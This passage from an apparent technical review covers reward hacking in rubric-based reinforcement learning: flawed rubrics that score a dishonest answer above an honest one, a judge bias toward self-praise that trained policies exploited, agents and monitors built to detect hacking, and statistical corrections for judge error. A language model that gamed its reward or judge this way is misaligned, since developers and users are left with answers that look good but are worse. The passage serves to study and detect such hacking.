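The researchers also found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the signal followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The signal can't detect a bad rubric, because the target answers are written to satisfy that rubric.

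The same measurements show that the training achieved little. The panel gave the untrained medical model a score of 0.75 when the model could read the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38.

### What the rubric leaves out

To isolate the rubric's error, the panel compared answers from the trained and original models twice, once with the rubric and once with only general instructions about quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent without it. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the change in instructions.

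The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6 per cent to errors and other things it should avoid. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. Over training, the share of criteria for what to include that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share they met for what to avoid fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

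However, the instructions without the rubric amounted to a different rubric, one that favours the original model's shorter answers. They asked for a rating of conciseness and told the panel that a long answer with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The panel's scale for factual correctness also counts mistakes, so a longer answer can score lower without a higher rate of error. When answers to the same prompt satisfied more of the rubric, they tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more false claims (0.18), but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the rubric score (−0.03). A patient would still read more false statements, but the evidence doesn't show that each claim had become more likely to be false.

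Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In a small run reported in *Autorubric* (2026), the average answer became a third shorter. The rubrics in that run had four to nine criteria each, while the medical rubrics averaged about 26, which gives a policy many more ways to earn points.

A rubric can also demand the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics for tasks that the supplied evidence could not settle. One task demanded an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents gave no such figure. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0 per cent, on the grounds that no prevention trials existed. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents support no figure scored 36.

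Across 150 tasks, 8 to 26 per cent of the rubrics from each of eleven models rewarded a dishonest answer at least as highly as the honest one. A more accurate judge would only apply these flawed criteria more strictly. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training, because remedies applied during training leave the flaws in place.

### Injecting a bias of known size

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer the judge's errors from a panel that also makes errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead built a bias into the judge. They start from the equation

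judge's score = gold reward + bias + noise

where the gold reward is fitness. If the noise is random, it averages out over many answers, and the reward error of a policy is its average bias. They define reward hacking as a period of training in which the average bias rises and the average gold reward doesn't.

One copy of a language model graded answers by the rubric, and a second copy added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The feature was a particular choice of words, a friendly closing phrase, praise for the answer itself or a rigid format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either an instruction-following or a health dataset, and hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. Training on health prompts with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised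 it to 47.4.

Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin early when good answers already contained the exploited feature about as often as bad ones did, and late when good answers mostly lacked it. Ordinary training reinforces whatever good answers happen to contain, so if they share a shortcut, training reinforces it from the start. This pattern comes from only six runs and needs further testing.

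Wang and colleagues then asked a language-model agent to find when the hacking began, using the training logs but without access to the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, and narrowed down when it had spread. Its best version found hacking in all six runs and missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read a few answers from one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer that ends with self-praise looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when most later answers end the same way.

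The researchers tested the agent only on the six runs that contained hacking, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Their stand-in for the gold reward was the same judge without the bonus, so it shared any biases the judge already had. Two of the researchers graded a sample from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because they used the same rubrics, this comparison can reveal errors in the judge's grading but not in the rubrics.

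### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for hacking in ordinary runs with no added bias. They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark with its own rubrics. The researchers call these the proxy judge and the gold judge. In the earlier experiments on overoptimisation, the gold reward model defined fitness, but here the gold judge only estimates it. They tracked four quantities:

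- the gold judge's score
- the proxy–gold gap, which is the proxy judge's score minus the gold judge's
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects
- the reward on the training prompts under the full rubric, which shows whether a remedy merely slows learning

In the medical run with the largest model, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 by step 600.

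The remedy is to leave out a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The grader scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. The table shows the largest model's gold score and overclaim fraction, averaged over steps 400 to 600, and its highest gold score at any step. All figures are percentages.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: gold | Medical: peak | Medical: overclaim | Science: gold | Science: peak | Science: overclaim |
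|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 31.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 67.5 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 30.9 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 69.4 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 31.5 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 29.5 |

The reward on the training prompts barely changed. In medicine, dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

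Dropout mainly slows the decline, and the peaks with and without dropout differ much less than the later averages. A developer who can run the gold judge every 20 steps could stop an ordinary run at its peak, which is higher than any of the later averages with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

Yang and colleagues suggest a mechanism. The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces an answer according to its lead over the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the training signal is noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. They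 offer this explanation only as an intuition.

Rubrics often contain criteria that repeat each other, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria cover the same demand, dropping each with a 50 per cent chance removes the demand only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes it half the time. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their comparisons.

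Nearly all these results come from single runs. The exception is 50 per cent dropout for the medium-sized model in medicine, which the researchers ran twice, getting average gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so only the first dropout run showed a gain. The advantage of dropping similar criteria together also depends on which of these two runs it is compared with. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more than twice the 3.1-point difference between the two runs, but most of the other gains are no larger than that difference.

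### What diverging curves establish

Yang and colleagues conclude that divergence between the proxy and gold scores over time indicates hacking, even though neither judge's scores are ground truth. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because either judge may be generally lenient or strict. Such a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises.

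The argument works if the gold judge's bias is fixed, because any fall in its score during training then equals a fall in fitness. But judges tend to be biased towards or against particular kinds of answer, and training changes the mix of answers. The proxy judge's score became misleading in this way, and the gold judge's score could too.

Suppose training raises the share of answers that follow a stock template from 10 to 80 per cent, and everyone agrees that the other answers are worth 0.6. The table shows three possibilities for the template answers.

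| True worth of a template answer | Proxy judge's score | Gold judge's score | Average fitness | Proxy curve | Gold curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.84 |

The top two rows have identical curves, but fitness falls in one and stays level in the other. A widening gap therefore proves that at least one judge's error changed during training, but it doesn't show which judge's. In the bottom row, fitness falls as far as in the top row, but the judges agree throughout, so there is no gap.

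Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule out that the gold judge's errors changed with the policy, so they also looked at the answers. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Few readers would want these, so the gold judge was probably right to give them lower scores. The medical evidence is weaker because the gold score there fell only about 3 points from its peak.

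### Errors that judges share

The bottom row of the table is a realistic worry. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from three companies as judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula for ensembles of reward models, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had a similar make-up.

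*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in a pair relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. All nine models disagreed with the majority on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

Judges of unequal strength appear to share fewer mistakes than judges of similar strength. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and smaller open ones. A gap between the scores of a weak judge and a strong one is therefore more informative than a gap between two strong judges. When a developer upgrades the training judge, the gap may shrink partly because the two judges now share more mistakes.

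The choice of reference can also change the result. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the configuration of the reference model, which decided whether an answer was dishonest. The measured failure rate moved from 33 to 76 per cent.

These studies include almost no human judgements of fitness. Yang and colleagues collected none. Mahmoud and colleagues had medical and science experts grade about 3,200 criteria in each domain, but the answers came from older GPT-4 models, not the trained policies. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored 79 to 81 against the experts, the strong training judge 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. The strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejected a criterion that the strong judge had credited, the experts might have agreed with either.

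*RubricRL* (2025) reports human preferences between trained image-generation models. People chose the best image for each of 100 prompts, and they picked the rubric-trained model's most often. Images are much easier to judge at a glance than medical advice, where a fluent answer can hide a mistake. For medical policies, expert ratings of answers from early and late in training could distinguish between the rows of the table. Statistical methods that use a small human-labelled sample to correct a language-model judge would keep the number of ratings manageable.

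## Whether tests of a reward model predict the policy it will train

Training a policy and having people judge it costs far more than scoring a reward model on a fixed set of questions, so developers usually choose a reward model by its test score. The standard score is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which R scores the better answer highest. Each item has a prompt, one answer known to be better and one or more known to be worse. The test needs only a judgment of which answer is better, so nobody has to assign F a numerical value.

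The identity that splits fitness into expected reward and reward error suggests that accuracy is an incomplete guide. Accuracy covers only the answers in the test set, and it counts ordering mistakes but ignores their size. It also doesn't measure how easily a training algorithm can increase R.

Suppose a prompt has five possible answers with fitness 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. One reward model scores them 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It orders only 4 of the 10 pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, but the policy that maximises its score gives the best answer. Another reward model scores them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 6. It orders 6 of the 10 pairs correctly, but the policy that maximises its score gives the worst answer.

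### Test scores compared with trained policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the loss of fitness. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn to define fitness and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the copy agreed with the fitness-defining model on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a widely used test set. They then optimised a policy against the copy and recorded the policy's gain in fitness as a share of the gain from optimising fitness directly.

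The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Copies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The most informative test items compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good answers with middling ones for reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy further.

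If a copy's score R were fitness F plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine how much F rises with R. At 90 per cent accuracy, each extra point of R would come with about 0.9 extra points of F. Some of the pairings departed far from this relationship. With one model defining fitness, strong best-of-n optimisation hardly lowered fitness, and with another it lowered fitness for nearly every copy. The correlations are also probably too high, because the ten models differed only in their random label errors. Reward models from different developers also differ systematically, for example in how highly they score long answers.

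*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which came from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. For most items the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. One group of items checks for arbitrary preferences among right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should give them scores that differ less from one another than from the scores of wrong answers. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

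The new benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87. However, picking one of 16 answers is almost the same task as picking one of four, and best-of-16 has a KL divergence from the policy of only about 1.8, so it still chooses answers the policy would ordinarily give. The 113 models also ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among the top ten.

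The results of reinforcement learning were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised this average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation reached with the same comparisons. For each reward model, they reported the best snapshot from any stage of training, across several settings. Picking the best snapshot requires knowing the true results, and it hides any fall in performance later in the run.

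Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in reinforcement learning because they were built from a different model than the policy. The policy came from Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, while the failing reward models came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta built on the same base with different final training. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

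In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Both answers in each of their 2,830 pairs are of good general quality, but one meets the user's criteria and the other violates them. No reward model was right more than 76 per cent of the time. They report that their benchmark predicts policy performance better than two earlier personalised benchmarks. Its rank correlation with policy performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks.

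These correlations rest on only six reward models. Even if the benchmark were unrelated to the results, a ranking of six models would reach 0.37 by chance about one time in four, and 0.26 about one time in three. Ma, Gao and colleagues defend the ranking by noting that each model's accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs and is precise to about 3 points. That establishes the order of the models on the benchmark, but it doesn't make up for having so few models. The judge that graded the trained policies also used the same personal criteria as the benchmark, which should have made their rankings agree more.

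### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

Accuracy might predict training poorly because it treats all mistakes alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed what different mistakes do during policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes most reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest setting there is one prompt, and its answers have nothing in common. The policy holds an adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes an answer's score at the rate

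push = probability of the answer × (its R − the policy's average R)

They ran a small example with five answers. The best has F = 1, a mediocre one has F = 0.8, and three bad ones each have F = −1. The starting policy gives the best answer 5 per cent of the time, the mediocre one 50 per cent and each bad one 15 per cent. The table adds two errors to their example and gives the push on each answer at the first step.

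| Error in R | Best answer | Mediocre answer | One bad answer | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.15 | |
| That bad answer gets −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.09 | Harmless |
| Mediocre answer gets −1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.02 | Helpful |
| That bad answer gets 2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.23 | Harmful |

With a perfect R, the mediocre answer at first gets eight times the push of the best one, because it is ten times as common and its reward is 0.8 rather than 1. The best answer's probability falls, and the policy gets stuck on the mediocre answer. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the push toward the best answer is an advantage of only 0.2 multiplied by a tiny probability. Scoring the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this, and training moves straight to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare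 enough at the start.

Scoring a bad answer at −0.5 is harmless because the score stays below the policy's average, so the answer keeps losing probability. Scoring it at 2 leads to ordinary reward hacking. A mediocre score can also do harm if the bad answer is common at the start of training, because the policy can get stuck on it.

Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never gives are also harmless for a while. The proof covers only a short stretch of training, because the highest starting probability it allows for these answers shrinks by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, for every ten training steps at the learning rate in the example. This is consistent with the theorems on test error, which describe a policy that has finished optimising and found the rare answer.

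Scoring mediocre answers too low helps only when they have little in common with the best answers. If the two are similar enough, lowering the mediocre answer's score also makes the policy less likely to give the best one, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never reach the best answer. Good and mediocre answers from a language model often share most of their content. In a test with a real model, Shang and colleagues rewarded answers for obeying two added instructions, one much easier than the other. When each instruction earned half the reward, the policy could learn only the easy one. When it was rewarded only for obeying both, it learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest.

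They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to define fitness. They measured the 13 reward models' accuracy against the preferences of the model that defined fitness, both on the training prompts and on *RewardBench 2*. The table shows the gain in fitness for three of the 13.

| | Llama 8B reward model | InternLM2 1.8B reward model | Gemma 2B reward model |
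|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training prompts | 81.0% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| Gain for Llama 1B policy | 0.348 | −1.945 | 0.403 |
| Gain for Llama 3B policy | 0.268 | 0.220 | 0.329 |
| Gain for OLMo 1B policy | 0.212 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Gain for Qwen 1.7B policy | 2.113 | −0.969 | 2.011 |

Of the 13 reward models, the Llama one had the highest accuracy on *RewardBench 2* and the Gemma one the lowest, yet the Gemma one trained a better policy in three cases out of four. The InternLM2 reward model was disastrous for two policies but the best of the 13 for the OLMo policy. Its accuracy on the training prompts was higher than that of the Llama and Gemma reward models, so that test would not have predicted the two failures. Its low *RewardBench 2* score would have, but a developer who rejected it because of that score would have lost the best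 reward model for OLMo.

Over all 13 reward models, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was negatively correlated with the gain in fitness. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted the gain better, and a revised version was better still in most cases. The revised version does not count a wrong ordering as an error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average, because those answers lose probability anyway. No version reached a correlation of 0.4, partly because many of the reward models were about equally useful. For the Llama 1B policy, 12 of the 13 produced gains between 0.35 and 0.46, so their order depends on small differences. An accuracy test is more useful for excluding very bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones, though the InternLM2 case shows that it can also fail to exclude a very bad one.

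### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in robotics and control have tried a more ambitious comparison, which measures the distance between R and F as functions. This is difficult because two rewards can look very different and still favour exactly the same policies. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are favoured, and neither does potential-based shaping. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount.

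*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both kinds of change. It first replaces each reward r with a standard version:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from one distribution, and A is a random action. If r contains shaping, the bracket cancels the Φ(s) and Φ(s′) terms, and what remains averages to zero because S and S′ have the same distribution. The distance is then

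√((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the standard versions of R and F over random transitions, as *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) sets it out. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1. For a chatbot that answers in one step, EPIC roughly amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating what is left.

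The EPIC distance between R and the true reward limits the regret of a policy that is optimal for R. In experiments, it also predicted how well trained policies did, even in environments the researchers hadn't used to compute it. *STARC* (2023) argues that the limit should instead apply to the true reward lost as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If every policy in some environment scores between 99.9 and 100, a guarantee of losing no more than 1 point allows even the worst policy.

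A distance is called sound if a small value guarantees a small loss in this relative sense, and complete if a large value guarantees that R gives a higher score to some policy that is substantially worse. *STARC* proves that EPIC is neither and gives a family of distances that are both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that all sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors, so the choice among them matters little. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses one that ranges from 0 to 1 and notes that almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A learned reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward is therefore about as good as a random one.

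A sound distance can't overlook rare behaviour the way a test error can, but computing it requires knowing F, including for behaviour that hardly ever occurs. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* and also show that estimates of the distance can be wrong. In a simulated running task, an estimated STARC distance was 0.67 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should be at zero, and only 0.25 for a reward with an irrelevant extra goal.

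Their own method uses only pairs of recorded runs, one preferred and one rejected. It trains a policy to imitate the rejected runs, then improves it in steps towards the preferred ones, which produces a series of policies in a known order. A reward model's score is the rank correlation between that order and the model's own ranking of the policies. In the running task, the true reward and its shaped copy both scored 0.99, a reward with a small irrelevant goal scored 0.75, one with a large irrelevant goal scored 0.52, and a random reward scored −0.93. Checking only whether each reward preferred the right run of each pair gave the first four the same perfect score.

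The method assumes that the preferred runs come from an expert who behaves optimally, and Wang, Ou and colleagues tested it on only two tasks. They acknowledge that a high score is evidence for R only within the behaviour the recorded runs cover. A policy trained on R may behave in ways those runs don't cover, and the score doesn't measure how R rewards that behaviour.

Even a distance of zero doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the hungry–thirsty gridworld, a reward that copies the fitness function F is at distance zero from it, but the agent that learned from that reward still ate very little.

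### Training new policies on a fixed reward

The remaining option is to train policies and see how well they do. Researchers had often judged the policy that trained while R was still learning, which favoured the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022) froze the finished R and used it to train new policies from random starting points. Some of these failed, in both small discrete tasks and simulated control tasks, although the original policy had done well. They call this a relearning failure, and found that its severity could depend on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its training data.

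The identity suggests one way this can happen. A reward model trained alongside a policy only has to be accurate about that policy's behaviour at each stage, and later updates can shift its errors to behaviour the policy has already abandoned. A new policy trained on the final R may start with that behaviour, or pass through it, and get stuck. The original policy's fitness is therefore better evidence about the whole sequence of rewards than about the final R.

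Relearning sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a flawed reward with human feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the optimum in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and a pandemic. In the insulin task, however, fitness deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They recommend using the same number of steps for both. A reward corrected this way is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation, as were the reward trees for FoodLava and LunarLander.

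Wang, Ou and colleagues object that judging R by the policy trained on it confuses the quality of the reward with the quality of the training. A good reward can produce a bad policy if the training algorithm is unstable or its settings are poor. Wen, Lou and colleagues likewise note that a bad final policy doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. In the hungry–thirsty experiments, the ranking of the rewards changed with the training algorithm.

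Developers can partly separate the two faults by comparing the trained policy's learned reward with that of a policy known to be better, such as one that imitates an expert. If the better policy also earns more learned reward, R ranks the two correctly and training failed to find the better one. If it earns less, as the always-plain policy does in the chatbot example, R is at fault. The check needs no further training, but developers may not have a better policy for a new task.

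How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. Someone who publishes a reward model for others to use needs to know how it behaves with many policies and algorithms, and a single training run is weak evidence of that. A company that will use R once only needs to know how it works with its own model and algorithm. The same R can be the best choice for one policy and ruinous for another, as happened with the InternLM2 reward model, so a trial run measures the right thing for this company. Somebody still has to judge the policy that each trial produces, and running several trials with different random seeds requires more judgements.

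## Estimating fitness from many automatic scores and few human ones

People have to judge a trained policy at some point, but they need to grade only some of its outputs. Fitness equals expected reward minus reward error for any automatic score, including the grades of a language-model judge that wasn't used in training. A developer can measure these two quantities separately. The judge grades thousands of the policy's outputs, which gives the policy's average score almost exactly. People then grade a few hundred of these outputs, chosen at random, which shows how much the judge overrates them on average. Subtracting this overrating from the average score gives an estimate of fitness, with the human grades standing in for F.

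Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For pass/fail grades, where a pass counts 1 and a fail 0, the estimate is

pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large sample − average of (judge's grade − human grade) on the small sample

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size and derive its variance. In simpler notation,

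variance = p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

The judge alone grades n outputs and passes a share p of them. People and the judge both grade another m outputs and disagree on a share d of them. The judge overrates these m outputs by b on average. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose the judge passes 80 per cent of 10,000 outputs. People and the judge then both grade another 400. On 17 per cent of these, the judge passes an output that people fail, and on 2 per cent it fails an output that people pass. The judge therefore overrates the outputs by 17 − 2 = 15 points on average, and the corrected pass rate is 65 per cent. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 + (0.19 − 0.0225) / 400 = 0.000435, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. The 400 human grades alone would have given a standard error of 2.4 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the human sample, so another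 10,000 grades from the judge would barely reduce it.

The uncorrected figure of 80 per cent is wrong by 15 points, although its standard error is only 0.4 points. Because the judge's scores cost little, a developer can collect enough of them to make the standard error as small as they like, but this doesn't remove the 15-point error.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still favour one of two policies that people pass equally often. For example, it might agree with people on 97 per cent of each policy's outputs. Its errors on the first policy are evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails, but it wrongly passes 2.5 per cent of the second's outputs and wrongly fails 0.5 per cent. The second policy then scores 2 percentage points higher, which is more than two standard errors with 10,000 outputs from each. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the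 Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### How many human grades a judge can replace

In the example, people would have had to grade 523 outputs to reach the same precision without the judge, so the 10,000 automatic grades saved 123 human ones, a useful but modest saving. The saving depends on how much the judge's errors vary from one output to another. The judge's average bias matters much less, because the correction removes it.

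A judge with no average bias can even make the estimate less precise. Suppose people and the judge each pass 65 per cent of the outputs, but the judge wrongly passes 15 per cent of all outputs and wrongly fails another 15 per cent. The correction is zero on average, but it has to be estimated from very noisy differences between the judge's scores and the human ones, so the standard error rises to 2.8 points.

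A refinement called power tuning prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ:

pass rate = human pass rate on the small sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large sample − judge's pass rate on the small one)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight in the worked example is 0.66. Chen and colleagues show that for pass/fail grades no other method does better in large samples. They also prove that the original estimate, in large samples, always has a smaller variance than an older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which works backwards from the judge's rates of error on good and bad outputs. These are the figures for the example:

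| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 grades | 80% | 0.4 |
| People alone, 400 grades | 65% | 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 65% | 2.1 |
| The same with λ = 0.66 | 65% | 2.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 65% | 3.5 |

Even with unlimited automatic grades, power tuning removes at most a share ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example ρ² is 0.33, so adding automatic grades to 400 human grades gives at most the precision of about 600 human grades alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By that rule this judge is borderline, although it agrees with people on 81 per cent of outputs.

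These estimates become less reliable when people have graded only a few dozen outputs, because the best λ must also be estimated from those grades. Arawjo's software, evalstats, moves λ towards a more cautious value when there are few human labels, and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the policy's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but allow the error rates to vary only within limits set by the human-graded sample. In the worked example people fail 140 of the 400 outputs, and the judge passes 68 of those 140, so its rate of wrong passes would have to lie between about 44 and 53 per cent. With a tenth as many labels, the limits would be roughly 36 and 64 per cent. If the true rate falls outside the limits the estimate is biased, which they accept in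 return for less variance. Their mean squared error was up to about 9 per cent lower than that of comparable methods. When they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30 per cent lower than that of the best alternative, with the largest gains where labels were scarcest. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of human grades, so reductions of 9 and 30 per cent are equivalent to about 10 and 40 per cent more grading.

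### Why the human sample must come from the trained policy

The judge's overrating can grow during training, so a correction measured beforehand may be too small for the trained policy. Suppose the judge passed 43 per cent of outputs before training and people passed 40, but afterwards the judge passes 80 per cent and people pass 65. The overrating has grown from 3 points to 15. Subtracting the old 3-point correction from 80 gives 77 per cent, which is 12 points too high. The old correction also leaves the measured gain at 37 points, because it lowers both of the judge's figures equally, while the real gain is 25.

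The Rogan–Gladen correction can use error rates measured once for any policy, however many of its answers are good, provided the judge wrongly passes a fixed proportion of bad answers and wrongly fails a fixed proportion of good ones. Training can break this condition by changing which bad answers the policy gives. Suppose that before training the judge passed 5 per cent of the outputs that people failed and failed 2 per cent of those that people passed. Correcting the trained policy's score with these rates gives 83 per cent, which is further from the truth than the raw score.

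*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when two models share one correction of this kind. The effect depends on Youden's J, the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good from bad. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/J.

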